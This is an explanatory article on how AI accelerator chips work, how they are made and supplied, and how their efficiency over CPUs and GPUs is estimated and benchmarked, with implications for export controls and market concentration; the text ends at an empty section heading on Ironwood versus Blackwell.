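# How Specialized AI Chips Shape Which Capabilities Arrive First and Who Controls Them

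## What AI accelerators are and how they are made

An AI accelerator is a computer chip specialized for the arithmetic of neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common accelerators, and others include Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. An ordinary computer relies on a central processing unit (CPU), which runs any program acceptably but isn't specialized for efficiency at any one task. Leading AI companies spend more than half their money, between 54% and 62%, on chips and computing time, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry.

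Because so much of AI depends on this one class of chip, hardware that favors one kind of model could bring some capabilities earlier than others, and a firm or government that controls the supply could influence who can build advanced AI. The size of both effects depends on what the chips compute, how they differ from one another and who makes them.

### The arithmetic

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing any negative number with zero. During training, a developer runs the network over large amounts of data and adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. Inference is the use of the trained network, for instance each time somebody asks a chatbot a question.

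Suppose a layer has two neurons with two inputs each. One neuron has the weights 1 and 2, the other 3 and 4. Two examples go through together, one with the inputs 5 and 7 and the other with 6 and 8. The layer's work is then a multiplication of two matrices, or grids of numbers:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The 19 at the top left is the first neuron's total for the first example, 1×5 + 2×7. The other three entries are calculated the same way, for a total of eight multiplications and four additions. A large model mostly repeats this operation with much bigger matrices. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online guide for engineers *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a deep-learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications".

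Two properties make the operation easy to speed up. None of the four results depends on another, so separate circuits can compute them all at once. The arithmetic also grows faster than the data. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications on 2*n*² numbers, which is one multiplication per number fetched from memory at *n* = 2 and 64 at *n* = 128. A chip can therefore fetch a block of numbers once and do many operations on it, which How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* gives as the reason matrix hardware works so well. This reuse also saves a lot of energy, since *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the energy of fetching a number from memory outside the chip at roughly a thousand times that of one operation on it.

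Engineers measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point number is the computer's version of a decimal. Speed depends on precision, the number of bits used for each number. As a rule of thumb, halving the precision doubles the speed. Epoch AI notes that common formats for AI have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little more to gain. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's first TPU, which worked on 8-bit whole numbers. Multiplying two of these can take a sixth of the energy and chip area needed for 16-bit floating-point numbers. Eight bits were precise enough for inference, which was all Google used the chip for, but virtually all training at the time used floating point.

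### Four kinds of chip

A CPU repeatedly fetches values from memory, performs a calculation and stores the result. Memory is slow compared with arithmetic, so the processor often waits for data, a problem called the von Neumann bottleneck. To shorten the wait, CPUs devote much of their silicon to caches, which keep data close by, and to circuits that manage the flow of instructions. According to Nvidia's programming guide, a CPU can run a few tens of instruction sequences, or threads, in parallel.

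A GPU uses more of its transistors for arithmetic than a CPU does, and it runs thousands of threads at once, each slower than a CPU's. GPUs began as fixed hardware for drawing 3D scenes. In 2006 Nvidia introduced CUDA, software that let programmers use its GPUs for any kind of computation. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, a modern GPU has 2,500 to 5,000 arithmetic units. This suits matrix multiplication well, but each unit must still read its inputs from registers or shared memory and write its intermediate results back. Later GPUs also contain Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply matrices.

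A TPU avoids most of that traffic. It is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip for one class of work, and at its center is a systolic array, a grid of multipliers wired directly to their neighbors. In the example above, four cells would hold the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4. The input 5 enters the cell with weight 1, which passes the product, 5, to the cell with weight 2. That cell multiplies the input 7 by 2 and adds the product it received to get 19, which leaves the grid without any intermediate trip to memory. Meanwhile, the input 5 moves on to the cell with weight 3 to start the second neuron's total.

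The first TPU had 65,536 such cells. Jouppi and colleagues report that data buffers took up 37% of its silicon, arithmetic 30% and control 2%, and that control takes up a much larger share of a CPU or GPU. This design makes a TPU less flexible. It cannot run a word processor, and it reaches full speed only on matrices large enough to fill the grid.

GPUs and TPUs keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data quickly. Even HBM is too slow for part of the work. A language model processes a prompt all at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. It then produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and has to read the weights again for every token. Patel and Singh write that a GPU's matrix units sit largely idle during this second stage.

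Dataflow chips, such as those of Groq and Cerebras, address this problem by holding the model in on-chip memory, called SRAM. They also rely heavily on the compiler, the program that turns a developer's code into instructions for the chip. One example is Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, which uses technology that Nvidia licensed from Groq in December 2025. According to Nvidia, the compiler schedules every calculation and data transfer to the clock cycle before the workload starts, so the system loses no time settling conflicts between transfers while it runs.

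The weak point is memory capacity. A rack of 256 Groq 3 chips holds 128 gigabytes (GB), less than a single Nvidia B200 GPU, and serving a model with 70 billion weights took about 576 first-generation Groq chips. Cerebras partly gets around this by making one chip out of an entire silicon wafer. The table gives figures for five chips. The Groq 3 row comes from Nvidia, and the rest come from Patel and Singh.

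| Chip | Kind | Main memory for the model | Capacity | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | GPU | HBM | 192 GB | 8 |
| Google Ironwood | TPU | HBM | 192 GB | 7.4 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Custom ASIC | HBM | 144 GB | 4.9 |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | Dataflow chip | SRAM | 0.5 GB | 150 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | Dataflow chip | SRAM | 44 GB | 21,000 |

In memory, at least, Nvidia's GPU and the custom chips of Google and Amazon now look much alike.

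### Two comparisons under one word

From most general to most specialized, the order is CPU, GPU, then TPU and Trainium, then the dataflow chips. The GPU's place in the middle causes confusion about whether it is specialized or general-purpose. Nvidia's programming guide describes GPUs as "specialized for highly parallel computations", while a March 2026 Nvidia article about the Groq 3 calls them "general-purpose workhorses". Google Cloud says the GPU is "still a general-purpose processor". CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, counts GPUs as AI chips and reserves "general-purpose" for processors such as CPUs.

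A GPU is specialized compared with a CPU but general-purpose compared with a TPU, so claims about the efficiency of specialized chips are hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. When CSET writes that AI chips are tens or even thousands of times faster and more efficient, it is comparing accelerators with CPUs. That figure has no bearing on whether a custom chip beats a GPU. Vendors advertise far smaller gaps there, with Amazon reporting 30–40% better price-performance for its chips than for comparable GPUs. It is clearest to call only the CPU "general-purpose" and to treat accelerator against CPU and custom chip against GPU as two separate questions.

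### From blueprint to laboratory

Nvidia designed its Rubin GPU, which went into full production in 2026, and left the manufacturing to other companies, as is usual for AI accelerators. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design accelerators. Google and Amazon do so with outside help. Epoch AI lists Broadcom as Google's long-running partner on the TPU, and Marvell and Alchip as partners of Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip unit.

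The blueprint goes to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading accelerators. Advanced fabrication depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. Huawei is the exception among the designers because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC, and it now builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain.

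SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the HBM, which is the most expensive part of an accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that memory accounted for 63% of spending on AI chip components by the end of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024. The logic die, the silicon that does the arithmetic, accounted for only 13–14%. TSMC then joins the die and the memory in a step called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, this step places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them.

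Packaging and memory seem to have limited production in 2025 more than the logic dies that do the arithmetic. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that year, by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. In September 2026, Chen (2026) reported shortages in both packaging and TSMC's most advanced fabrication processes in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. The shortages have led Google and Nvidia to explore using Intel as a backup manufacturer and packager, according to Li (2026) in *TSMC capacity crunch pushes Google, Nvidia closer to Intel*.

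After packaging, the supply chain again involves many companies. Server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Dell build the chips into racks, and Nvidia (2026) counts more than 350 factories in 30 countries working on the Rubin generation. The racks go to cloud companies, which rent out computing time, and to the laboratories that train and run models. The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production* mentions the cloud company CoreWeave and OpenAI, the laboratory behind ChatGPT, among the early customers.

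For some chips, one company handles the last stages. Google designs the TPU, installs most of its TPUs in its own data centers and trains its Gemini models on them. Amazon comes close with a cluster of roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, on which a separate company, Anthropic, trains and runs its Claude models.

### Four claims

Arguments about AI chips often fail to separate four claims. The efficiency claim is that accelerators do AI work at a small fraction of the cost of CPUs, and that custom chips may improve on GPUs. The lock-in claim is that the chips tie AI to the kinds of model that suit them, so other designs struggle whatever their merits. There are already signs of this influence. Patel and Singh interpret several years of changes to attention, the operation that relates each token in a text to the others, as a "hardware-driven trajectory" in which each step cut the data a chip must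 re-read for every token. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns customers not to expect a model trained on one chip to perform well on another without further work. The concentration claim is that a few companies, especially chip designers, control the computing power that advanced AI needs. The chokepoint claim is that some steps in the supply chain have so few suppliers that a government can steer AI development by controlling those steps.

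CSET argues that advanced AI is impractical without the latest accelerators and that the United States and a small number of allies dominate their supply. It concludes that export controls on chips can protect those countries' lead.

The claims are still logically separate, and the evidence may support some and not others. A chip that was far more efficient than a CPU on every kind of parallel program would not favor any particular model design. Efficiency also does not concentrate the market by itself, since any number of firms could in principle sell efficient chips. Concentration comes from barriers such as the difficulty of fabricating chips and of abandoning CUDA. To use a concentrated market as a chokepoint, a government would also need legal authority over the companies concerned, some way to catch smuggling, and a product that buyers cannot easily replace. A chokepoint can also survive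 if chip design becomes less concentrated. If Google and Amazon took half of Nvidia's sales, for example, nearly all the chips would still come from TSMC.

The two efficiency comparisons matter to different claims. The chokepoint argument depends on a large gap between accelerators and CPUs, because a country that could train its models on CPUs at twice the cost would lose little if its supply of accelerators stopped. The gap between custom chips and GPUs hardly affects that argument, but it matters for concentration. A big advantage for custom chips would give Nvidia's largest customers a strong reason to leave, while a small one would make their choice depend more on software and on who can get capacity at TSMC.

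## Engineering calculations of the efficiency gap

A leading accelerator draws around 1,000 watts, and the heat makes it hard to go much higher. To do more arithmetic per second, a chip therefore has to use less energy per operation. Engineers measure that energy in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. At 1,000 watts, a chip that uses 1 pJ per operation can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, and one that uses 10 pJ can do at most a tenth as many. The energy per operation gives a first estimate of the efficiency gaps between accelerators and CPUs, and between custom chips and GPUs, without running a model.

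### The energy of one operation

The classic figures come from a table that Mark Horowitz of Stanford University published in 2014. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, reproduces them in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023). The figures are for chips with 45-nanometer transistors, several generations behind today's.

| Operation | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| Add two 32-bit whole numbers | 0.1 |
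| Multiply two 8-bit whole numbers | 0.2 |
| Multiply two 32-bit whole numbers | 3.1 |
| Add two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 0.4 |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Read 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 |
| Read 32 bits from off-chip memory | 640 |

Reading one number from off-chip memory takes as much energy as 173 multiplications of 32-bit floating-point numbers. A newer table in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) lists about 0.15 pJ for a 16-bit floating-point operation and about 5 pJ per bit for off-chip memory, or 80 pJ for a 16-bit number. Horowitz's figures work out to 0.75 pJ for the average 16-bit operation and 20 pJ per bit for memory. Arithmetic now takes about a fifth as much energy and memory access about a quarter as much, so the gap has not closed.

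On a CPU, processing an instruction takes far more energy than the arithmetic it performs. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020) gives 0.063 pJ for a 32-bit addition on a 28-nanometer chip. An ARM A-15 processor uses over 250 pJ to carry out one add instruction, about 4,000 times as much. It has to fetch the instruction, decode it and collect the numbers to add. It also predicts which instructions will come next so that it can start them early, and discards the work if the prediction is wrong.

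### Where accelerators save energy

GPUs don't do this guessing, so each instruction uses much less energy. Dally estimates that fetching and decoding a GPU instruction and collecting its input numbers takes about 30 pJ, on the same 45-nanometer basis as Horowitz's table. That is still a lot for one multiplication and one addition, so Nvidia made each instruction do more arithmetic. In 2017 it added an instruction that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a third matrix, using 64 multiplications and 64 additions. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others.

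| GPU instruction (16-bit) | Operations | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Total per operation (pJ) | Overhead as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 15.8 | 95% |
| Four multiply-adds | 8 | 6 | 30 | 4.5 | 83% |
| 4 × 4 matrix multiplication | 128 | 110 | 30 | 1.1 | 21% |

The energy per operation falls about 14-fold from the top row to the bottom, although the arithmetic itself hardly changes. Dally's overhead percentages run from 2,000% to 22%, but they seem to mix two definitions, since 2,000% is overhead relative to the arithmetic and 22% is close to overhead's share of the total.

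By 2026, instruction overhead on Nvidia's GPUs was down to about 11%, according to Dally (2026), in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*. Eliminating it entirely could therefore improve a current GPU's efficiency by only about 12%. Reducing this overhead is the largest saving accelerators make over CPUs, but it gives a TPU little advantage over a GPU.

Doing many identical operations at once makes a chip faster, but it saves energy only where the operations share an instruction or a memory access. Dally and colleagues measure both effects in Darwin, a chip that compares gene sequences. A specialized circuit does one step of the comparison in a single clock cycle, while an Intel server CPU needs 37. The chip has 4,096 such circuits, which are busy 98.5% of the time and so multiply the speed by another 4,034. Together the two factors make the comparison 150,000 times faster. The energy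 per step falls 26,000-fold, from 81,000 pJ to 3.1 pJ, of which only 0.3 pJ goes to arithmetic. The CPU program did not use vector instructions, which let a CPU process several numbers at once, so a better-tuned program would narrow the gap.

Lower precision saves energy because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. A 32-bit multiplication therefore has 1,024 bit pairs, while an 8-bit one has 64. Horowitz's figures of 3.1 pJ and 0.2 pJ match this ratio of 16 almost exactly. The energy needed to move a number is only proportional to its bits, however, so moving an 8-bit number takes a quarter of the energy of moving a 32-bit one. The whole chip's energy use therefore falls by a factor between 4 and 16, depending on how much of it goes to moving data.

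Low precision causes rounding error. A 4-bit format has only 16 possible values, and Nvidia gets more accuracy from them in two ways. Every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, which raises the storage to 4.5 bits per number. The conversion also clips rare extreme values so that the available values can be spaced more closely where most of the numbers are. Dally says this clipping makes four bits nearly as accurate as six.

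The last saving is distance. Dally's rule of thumb is 5 pJ to read a 32-bit word from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit, 50 pJ from a large memory spread across the chip, and 640 pJ from outside the chip. Large on-chip memories consist of many small ones, so 45 of the 50 pJ go on carrying the address and the data across the chip. Epoch AI models the cost of wires as

$$E = C_L \times L \times N \times V^2$$

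where *C_L* is the electrical capacitance of a given length of wire, *L* the average wire length, *N* the number of wires charged per operation and *V* the voltage. Halving the distance halves the energy.

Reusing data spreads the energy of each fetch over many multiplications. Multiplying two 128 × 128 matrices allows 64 multiplications per number fetched, so the 640 pJ fetch adds 10 pJ to each multiplication, still more than the 3.7 pJ for the arithmetic. With 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, it adds 1.25 pJ. The efficiency of large, regular matrix multiplications on an accelerator therefore comes mostly from data reuse rather than from the multipliers, and a model that needs scattered pieces of data loses much of the benefit.

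### Nvidia's thousandfold decade

Dally has used these savings to explain how the speed of a single Nvidia GPU rose from 3.94 trillion operations a second on the K20X in 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100 about ten years later. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) extends the explanation to the B200, which performs 20,000 trillion operations a second.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
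|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies in one package | not used | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The products match the increases in advertised speed, by factors of about 1,015 and 5,076. The factor of 12.5 for complex instructions is also close to the 14 that follows from the energy figures above.

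Number formats got shorter over the decade, so the operations being compared are not the same. The K20X worked on 32-bit numbers, while the H100 figure counts operations on 8-bit ones. In the 2026 lecture, Dally put the gain from each halving of precision at four or nearly four, which would make about 64 for the three halvings from 32 bits to 4. The total of 32 is lower because it assumes a gain of only two from the last halving.

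The factor of two for skipping zeros applies only when a developer has removed half of a network's weights in a fixed pattern of two zeros in every group of four. Without those zeros, the H100 does 2,000 trillion operations per second, about 500 times as many as the K20X. The B200's figure counts two large dies as one GPU, which Dally admits is cheating "a little bit". He gives its gain over the K20X as 5,000 times in speed but only 1,250 times in energy efficiency, which implies that it draws four times the power.

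Dally attributes only a threefold gain to twelve years of better manufacturing, and has an obvious interest in crediting Nvidia's designers with the rest. If the estimate is right, it weakens the chokepoint argument a little, because a country without access to the best factories could still adopt short number formats and complex instructions. But the estimate measures performance per watt, and an older factory also fits fewer transistors on each chip, so the country would need more chips as well as more electricity.

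### The 26-year estimate and the current trend

The CSET estimate of tens to thousands of times comes from an April 2020 report by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, who compared the best AI chips of the day with the best CPUs at training and running deep neural networks. They wrote that an AI chip a thousand times as efficient as a CPU is equivalent to 26 years of CPU improvements.

A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a thousandfold gain over 26 years means one doubling every 2.6 years, or about 30% a year. At that pace, a hundredfold advantage equals 17 years of CPU improvement and a tenfold advantage a little under nine. The 26-year figure is therefore the best case in a wide range, and it assumes that CPUs keep improving at the old rate. If CPU progress slows, CPUs would take longer to match the same advantage.

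Much of that advantage was a one-time jump. According to Epoch AI, leading AI chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, doubling roughly every 2.7 years. These figures do not quite match, because 40% annual growth doubles efficiency in about 2.1 years, and doubling every 2.7 years requires only 29%. Epoch AI's example is closer to the slower rate. Nvidia's 2024 B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as its 2020 A100, an increase of 32% a year. Accelerators now seem to improve about as fast as Khan and Mann assumed CPUs would.

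Dally's 1,250-fold gain in twelve years looks much faster, at about 81% a year, but most of the difference seems to come from precision. Without the factor of 32 for shorter formats, the gain is 39-fold, or about 36% a year, which is within Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI thinks the easy gains from precision are mostly gone, so the slower rate is probably the better guide to the next few years. Dally, however, expects formats well below four bits and sees room for several more doublings, while conceding that the next steps will be harder than the move from 32 bits to 16.

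At a trend of 30% to 40% efficiency gains a year, a country limited to five-year-old accelerators would use about four to five times as much energy for the same work. A country with no accelerators would use a thousand times as much at the top of the CSET range. On these figures, export controls that only stop new sales would do much less damage than controls that also removed the chips a country already owns.

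### Amdahl's law

An accelerator speeds up only the part of a program that it can run. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole. If a fraction *p* of the original running time becomes *s* times faster, then

$$\text{overall speedup}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Suppose an accelerator runs 95% of a program's work 100 times faster. That part now takes 0.95% of the program's original running time, and the other 5% takes as long as before. The total is 5.95% of the original time, so the program runs about 17 times faster. Even an infinitely fast accelerator could make it at most 20 times faster if it handled the same 95%. For an accelerator that is 1,000 times faster to speed up a whole program 100 times, it has to handle about 99.1% of the work.

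Darwin runs the gene comparison 150,000 times faster than a CPU, but it assembles a genome at most 15,000 times faster because the other stages of assembly gain less.

In AI, the work that an accelerator does not speed up includes preparing data, moving it between chips and setting up each piece of work. *The Configuration Wall* (2025) analyzes the set-up time, during which neither the accelerator nor the CPU that controls it does useful work. Each added option makes an accelerator suitable for more tasks but gives the CPU more to configure, so a more flexible chip can be slower overall. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) notes that when a model includes an operation that a custom chip does not support, that operation may run on the CPU instead.

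Amdahl's law also explains how hardware could favor one model design over another, as the lock-in claim holds. Suppose a new design needs only half the total computation of a standard model, but only 80% of its work suits the accelerator, compared with 95% for the standard model. If the standard model takes 100 units of time on a CPU, the new design takes 50. On an accelerator that does suitable work 100 times faster, the standard model takes 5.95 units and the new design takes 10.4, or 1.75 times as long. No real model has exactly these proportions, but the example shows how a small share of unsuitable work can cancel a large theoretical advantage.

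### The memory roofline

The other ceiling is memory bandwidth. As Patel and Singh set it out, the roofline model says that a chip's speed cannot exceed either its peak arithmetic speed or the rate at which memory can feed it:

$$\text{attainable speed}=\min(P_{\text{peak}},\; B\times I)$$

Here *P*peak is the peak speed in FLOP/s, *B* is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and *I* is the number of operations the program does for each byte it reads. On a graph of speed against *I*, the limit rises in a straight line and then goes flat, like a roof.

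The B200 has a peak of 10,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and a memory bandwidth of 8 trillion bytes a second, so it must do 1,250 operations per byte to reach its peak. Generating an answer for a single user takes only two operations per byte, one multiplication and one addition for each one-byte weight, which limits the chip to 0.16% of its peak. Serving many users together lets the chip reuse each weight for several tokens. However, for every token, the chip must also re-read that user's key-value cache, a separate record of their conversation. Patel and Singh conclude that this part of the work stays limited by memory however many users share the chip.

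SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) apply the model to a real server with eight B200s and a combined bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second. The server runs GLM-5, a Chinese language model with 744 billion weights. It reads only the weights that are active for each token, which take up about 21 gigabytes in 4-bit form. Dividing 64,000 gigabytes per second by 21 gives about 3,047 tokens per second for one user, and faster arithmetic would not raise that number.

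Actual speeds are much lower. TileRT, software built for fast single-user responses, reached 494 tokens per second on an eight-B200 server with short prompts and 340 with longer ones. Its 8-bit weights double the data per token to 42 gigabytes and halve the ceiling to about 1,520 tokens per second, so it reached 32% and 22% of that ceiling. SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to latency rather than bandwidth. A GPU normally runs a model as thousands of small programs, each with its own start-up delay, and the wait for the first byte from memory has not improved, even as bandwidth has grown two- to threefold with each generation.

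Dataflow chips such as those of Cerebras and Groq can go faster because their on-chip memory raises the maximum speed the hardware allows, while software on a GPU can only bring it closer to its existing maximum. Designers must choose the balance between memory and arithmetic before they know what models people will run, which Dally describes as the one kind of specialization that no chip can avoid. A model that needs a different balance leaves part of the chip idle. This is a milder form of lock-in than an unsupported operation, since the model still runs but costs more.

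### The accelerator wall

The gains from specialization may also run out. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) tried to separate improvements due to chip design from those due to better transistors. They used data on 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model how fast a chip should be, given its size, power, clock speed and manufacturing generation. They divided each accelerator's actual improvement by the improvement the model predicted, and called the result the chip specialization return. A value of 2 would mean designers had doubled what they got out of the same physical resources.

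For chips that mine Bitcoin, performance per unit of area rose 510-fold over several generations. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, so the remaining gain, the return from specialization, was only about 1.7-fold. Video-decoding chips became up to 64 times faster, but the return for the best of them was below 1, so designers got less out of each transistor than in the oldest chip. GPUs became four to six times faster in five graphics tests between 2011 and 2017, with returns of 0.95 to 1.44. Fuchs and Wentzlaff conclude that once transistors stop improving, accelerators will soon reach the limit of what specialization can offer.

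This seems to contradict Dally, who credits smaller transistors with a factor of 3 out of 5,000. One reason is that Fuchs and Wentzlaff count the number and speed of the transistors as physical progress, while Dally counts only performance per watt. Another is that the tasks differ. Computer Architecture Today, a blog on chip design, describes Bitcoin mining as a confined domain, because the calculation is fixed and there are few ways to improve on a reasonable design. Neural networks can tolerate less precise arithmetic and fewer weights, so designers were able to change the calculation itself.

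The starting point of each comparison matters most. Nvidia designed the K20X for graphics and scientific computing, so much of the later gain came from specializing its chips for AI for the first time. The Bitcoin comparison starts with a chip that already did nothing but mine Bitcoin. Nvidia has now made most of those first-time gains, with instruction overhead near its minimum and number formats down to four bits. Its future progress may look more like the Bitcoin case than its progress over the last decade did. If so, rivals could catch up more easily, and access to the newest factories would matter more than Dally's breakdown suggests.

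### From energy figures to working systems

The gap in energy per operation can be much larger than the gap between finished systems. Dally and colleagues compared published results for image recognition and found that a GPU processed about 7 times as many images per joule as a CPU, and a custom chip about 15 times as many. These gains are far smaller than the 4,000-fold overhead of a single CPU instruction, in part because the best CPU programs also use instructions that handle many numbers at once. The custom chip was about twice as efficient as the GPU because it used a different type of memory, while the two chips' arithmetic was almost equally efficient. Settling such differences requires benchmarks that run the same model on different chips.

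Software can change the result on the same chip. Dally reports that better software alone made Nvidia's H100 2.5 to 3 times faster on a standard test in six months, as large a gain as he credits to twelve years of smaller transistors. Xu and colleagues write that performance per watt varies with the number of simultaneous users, the text length and the numerical precision, and that a fair figure has to include the power used by the memory, the network and the controlling CPU.

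Peak arithmetic can also understate progress. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. An efficient chip can still be expensive. According to Dally, designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years, and a company that sells few chips has to recover more of that cost from each one.

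## Benchmarks that run the same model on different chips

A benchmark runs one model on several chips and measures how fast each chip runs it. The result includes delays that an energy calculation leaves out, such as slow software and waiting for memory or the controlling CPU. It also depends on who chose the model, who tuned the software and how quickly each user needed an answer. Those choices can now affect the result more than the chips do, so no single number describes the gap between custom chips and GPUs.

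### Google's first TPU

In 2013 Google estimated that its data centers would have to double their computing capacity if people used voice search for three minutes a day and CPUs ran the speech recognition. It designed, built and installed the first TPU in 15 months, aiming for ten times the cost-performance of a GPU. Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with two chips that Google used in the same data centers, an 18-core Intel Haswell server CPU and Nvidia's K80 GPU. The tests used six neural networks from Google's products, which represented 95% of the company's inference work and included part of Google Translate and the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

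The table gives the speed of one chip relative to one CPU. In a fully connected network, every neuron takes in all the outputs of the previous layer. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step. A convolutional network, common in image recognition, combines neighboring inputs.

| Network | K80 GPU vs. CPU | TPU vs. CPU | TPU vs. K80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected 1 | 2.5 | 41.0 | 16.7 |
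| Fully connected 2 | 0.3 | 18.5 | 60.0 |
| Recurrent 1 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| Recurrent 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Convolutional 1 | 1.6 | 40.3 | 25.4 |
| Convolutional 2 | 2.7 | 71.0 | 26.3 |
| Geometric mean | 1.1 | 14.5 | 13.2 |
| Mean weighted by Google's use | 1.9 | 29.2 | 15.3 |

The TPU was about 15 times as fast as the K80 GPU on Google's mix of work, but on individual networks it ranged from equally fast to 60 times as fast. Much of the variation came from memory. The TPU's memory delivered 34 gigabytes per second and the K80's 160, so the TPU was slowed by loading weights on networks that did little arithmetic with each one. On the fully connected and recurrent networks, its multipliers were active only 8% to 13% of the time. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the K80's type of memory would have made the TPU about three times as fast as it was on Google's mix.

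The comparison also depended on response time. The developers of the first fully connected network required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit, the GPU could handle only 16 requests at once, and it produced 13,461 answers per second. Handling 64 at once raised that to 36,465 but took 8.3 milliseconds. The TPU handled 200 at once in 7.0 milliseconds and produced 225,000 answers per second, 16.7 times as many as the GPU. Without the limit, the TPU produced at most 280,000, which was 7.7 times the GPU's 36,465. More than half of the TPU's advantage on this network therefore came from the response-time limit that Google's developers set.

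Jouppi and colleagues calculated work per watt in two ways. Counting the whole server's power, they found that the TPU did 17–34 times as much work per watt as the CPU and 14–16 times as much as the GPU. Leaving out the power of the CPU that controls the accelerator raises those figures to 41–83 and 25–29, and Google justified building the chip with the second calculation. Both use each server's maximum rated power, which favors the TPU. At a tenth of full load on one convolutional network, the TPU still drew 88% of its full power, compared with 66% for the GPU and 56% for the CPU.

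The GPU in this comparison was also poorly suited to the job. The K80's peak was 2.8 trillion floating-point operations per second, while the TPU's was 92 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers. Google left out Nvidia's newer Maxwell GPUs because they lacked the error-correcting memory Google required, and it turned off the K80's faster clock mode to limit power and cooling costs. The 15-fold advantage applies to the chips of 2015, because Nvidia has since added short number formats and matrix instructions to its GPUs. Dally credits those two changes with most of the GPUs' later gains.

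### Throughput, interactivity and cost per token

A chip running a language model has two measures of speed. Throughput is the number of tokens per second it processes for all users combined, and interactivity is the number of tokens per second one user receives.

Batching, which means processing several users' requests together, improves throughput but reduces interactivity. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for everyone in the batch, but each user waits longer for the next token. In one GPU configuration described by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, raising interactivity from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per GPU.

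The cost per token follows from throughput. If a chip costs *C* dollars an hour and processes *T* tokens a second, then

$$\text{cost per million tokens}=\frac{C}{3600\times T}\times 10^{6}$$

SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's Ironwood TPU costs $1.03 an hour when Google itself uses it, and that it processes 9,364 tokens a second when each user receives 20 tokens a second. That is 33.7 million tokens an hour, or about 3.1 cents per million tokens. If faster answers cut the chip's throughput to a thirtieth, a million tokens would cost 92 cents. A cost per token therefore means little without the interactivity, or tokens per second per user, at which it was measured.

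Many benchmarks also count the tokens in the prompt. In the test behind the Ironwood figures, each request has a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000, and "total tokens" includes both. Counting only the answer tokens would raise the cost from 3.1 cents to about 27 cents per million tokens.

The hourly cost is usually an estimate of total cost of ownership, which covers buying, housing and powering the chip over its life. Companies such as Google don't publish what they pay, so benchmark firms model it.

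### Ironwood against Blackwell

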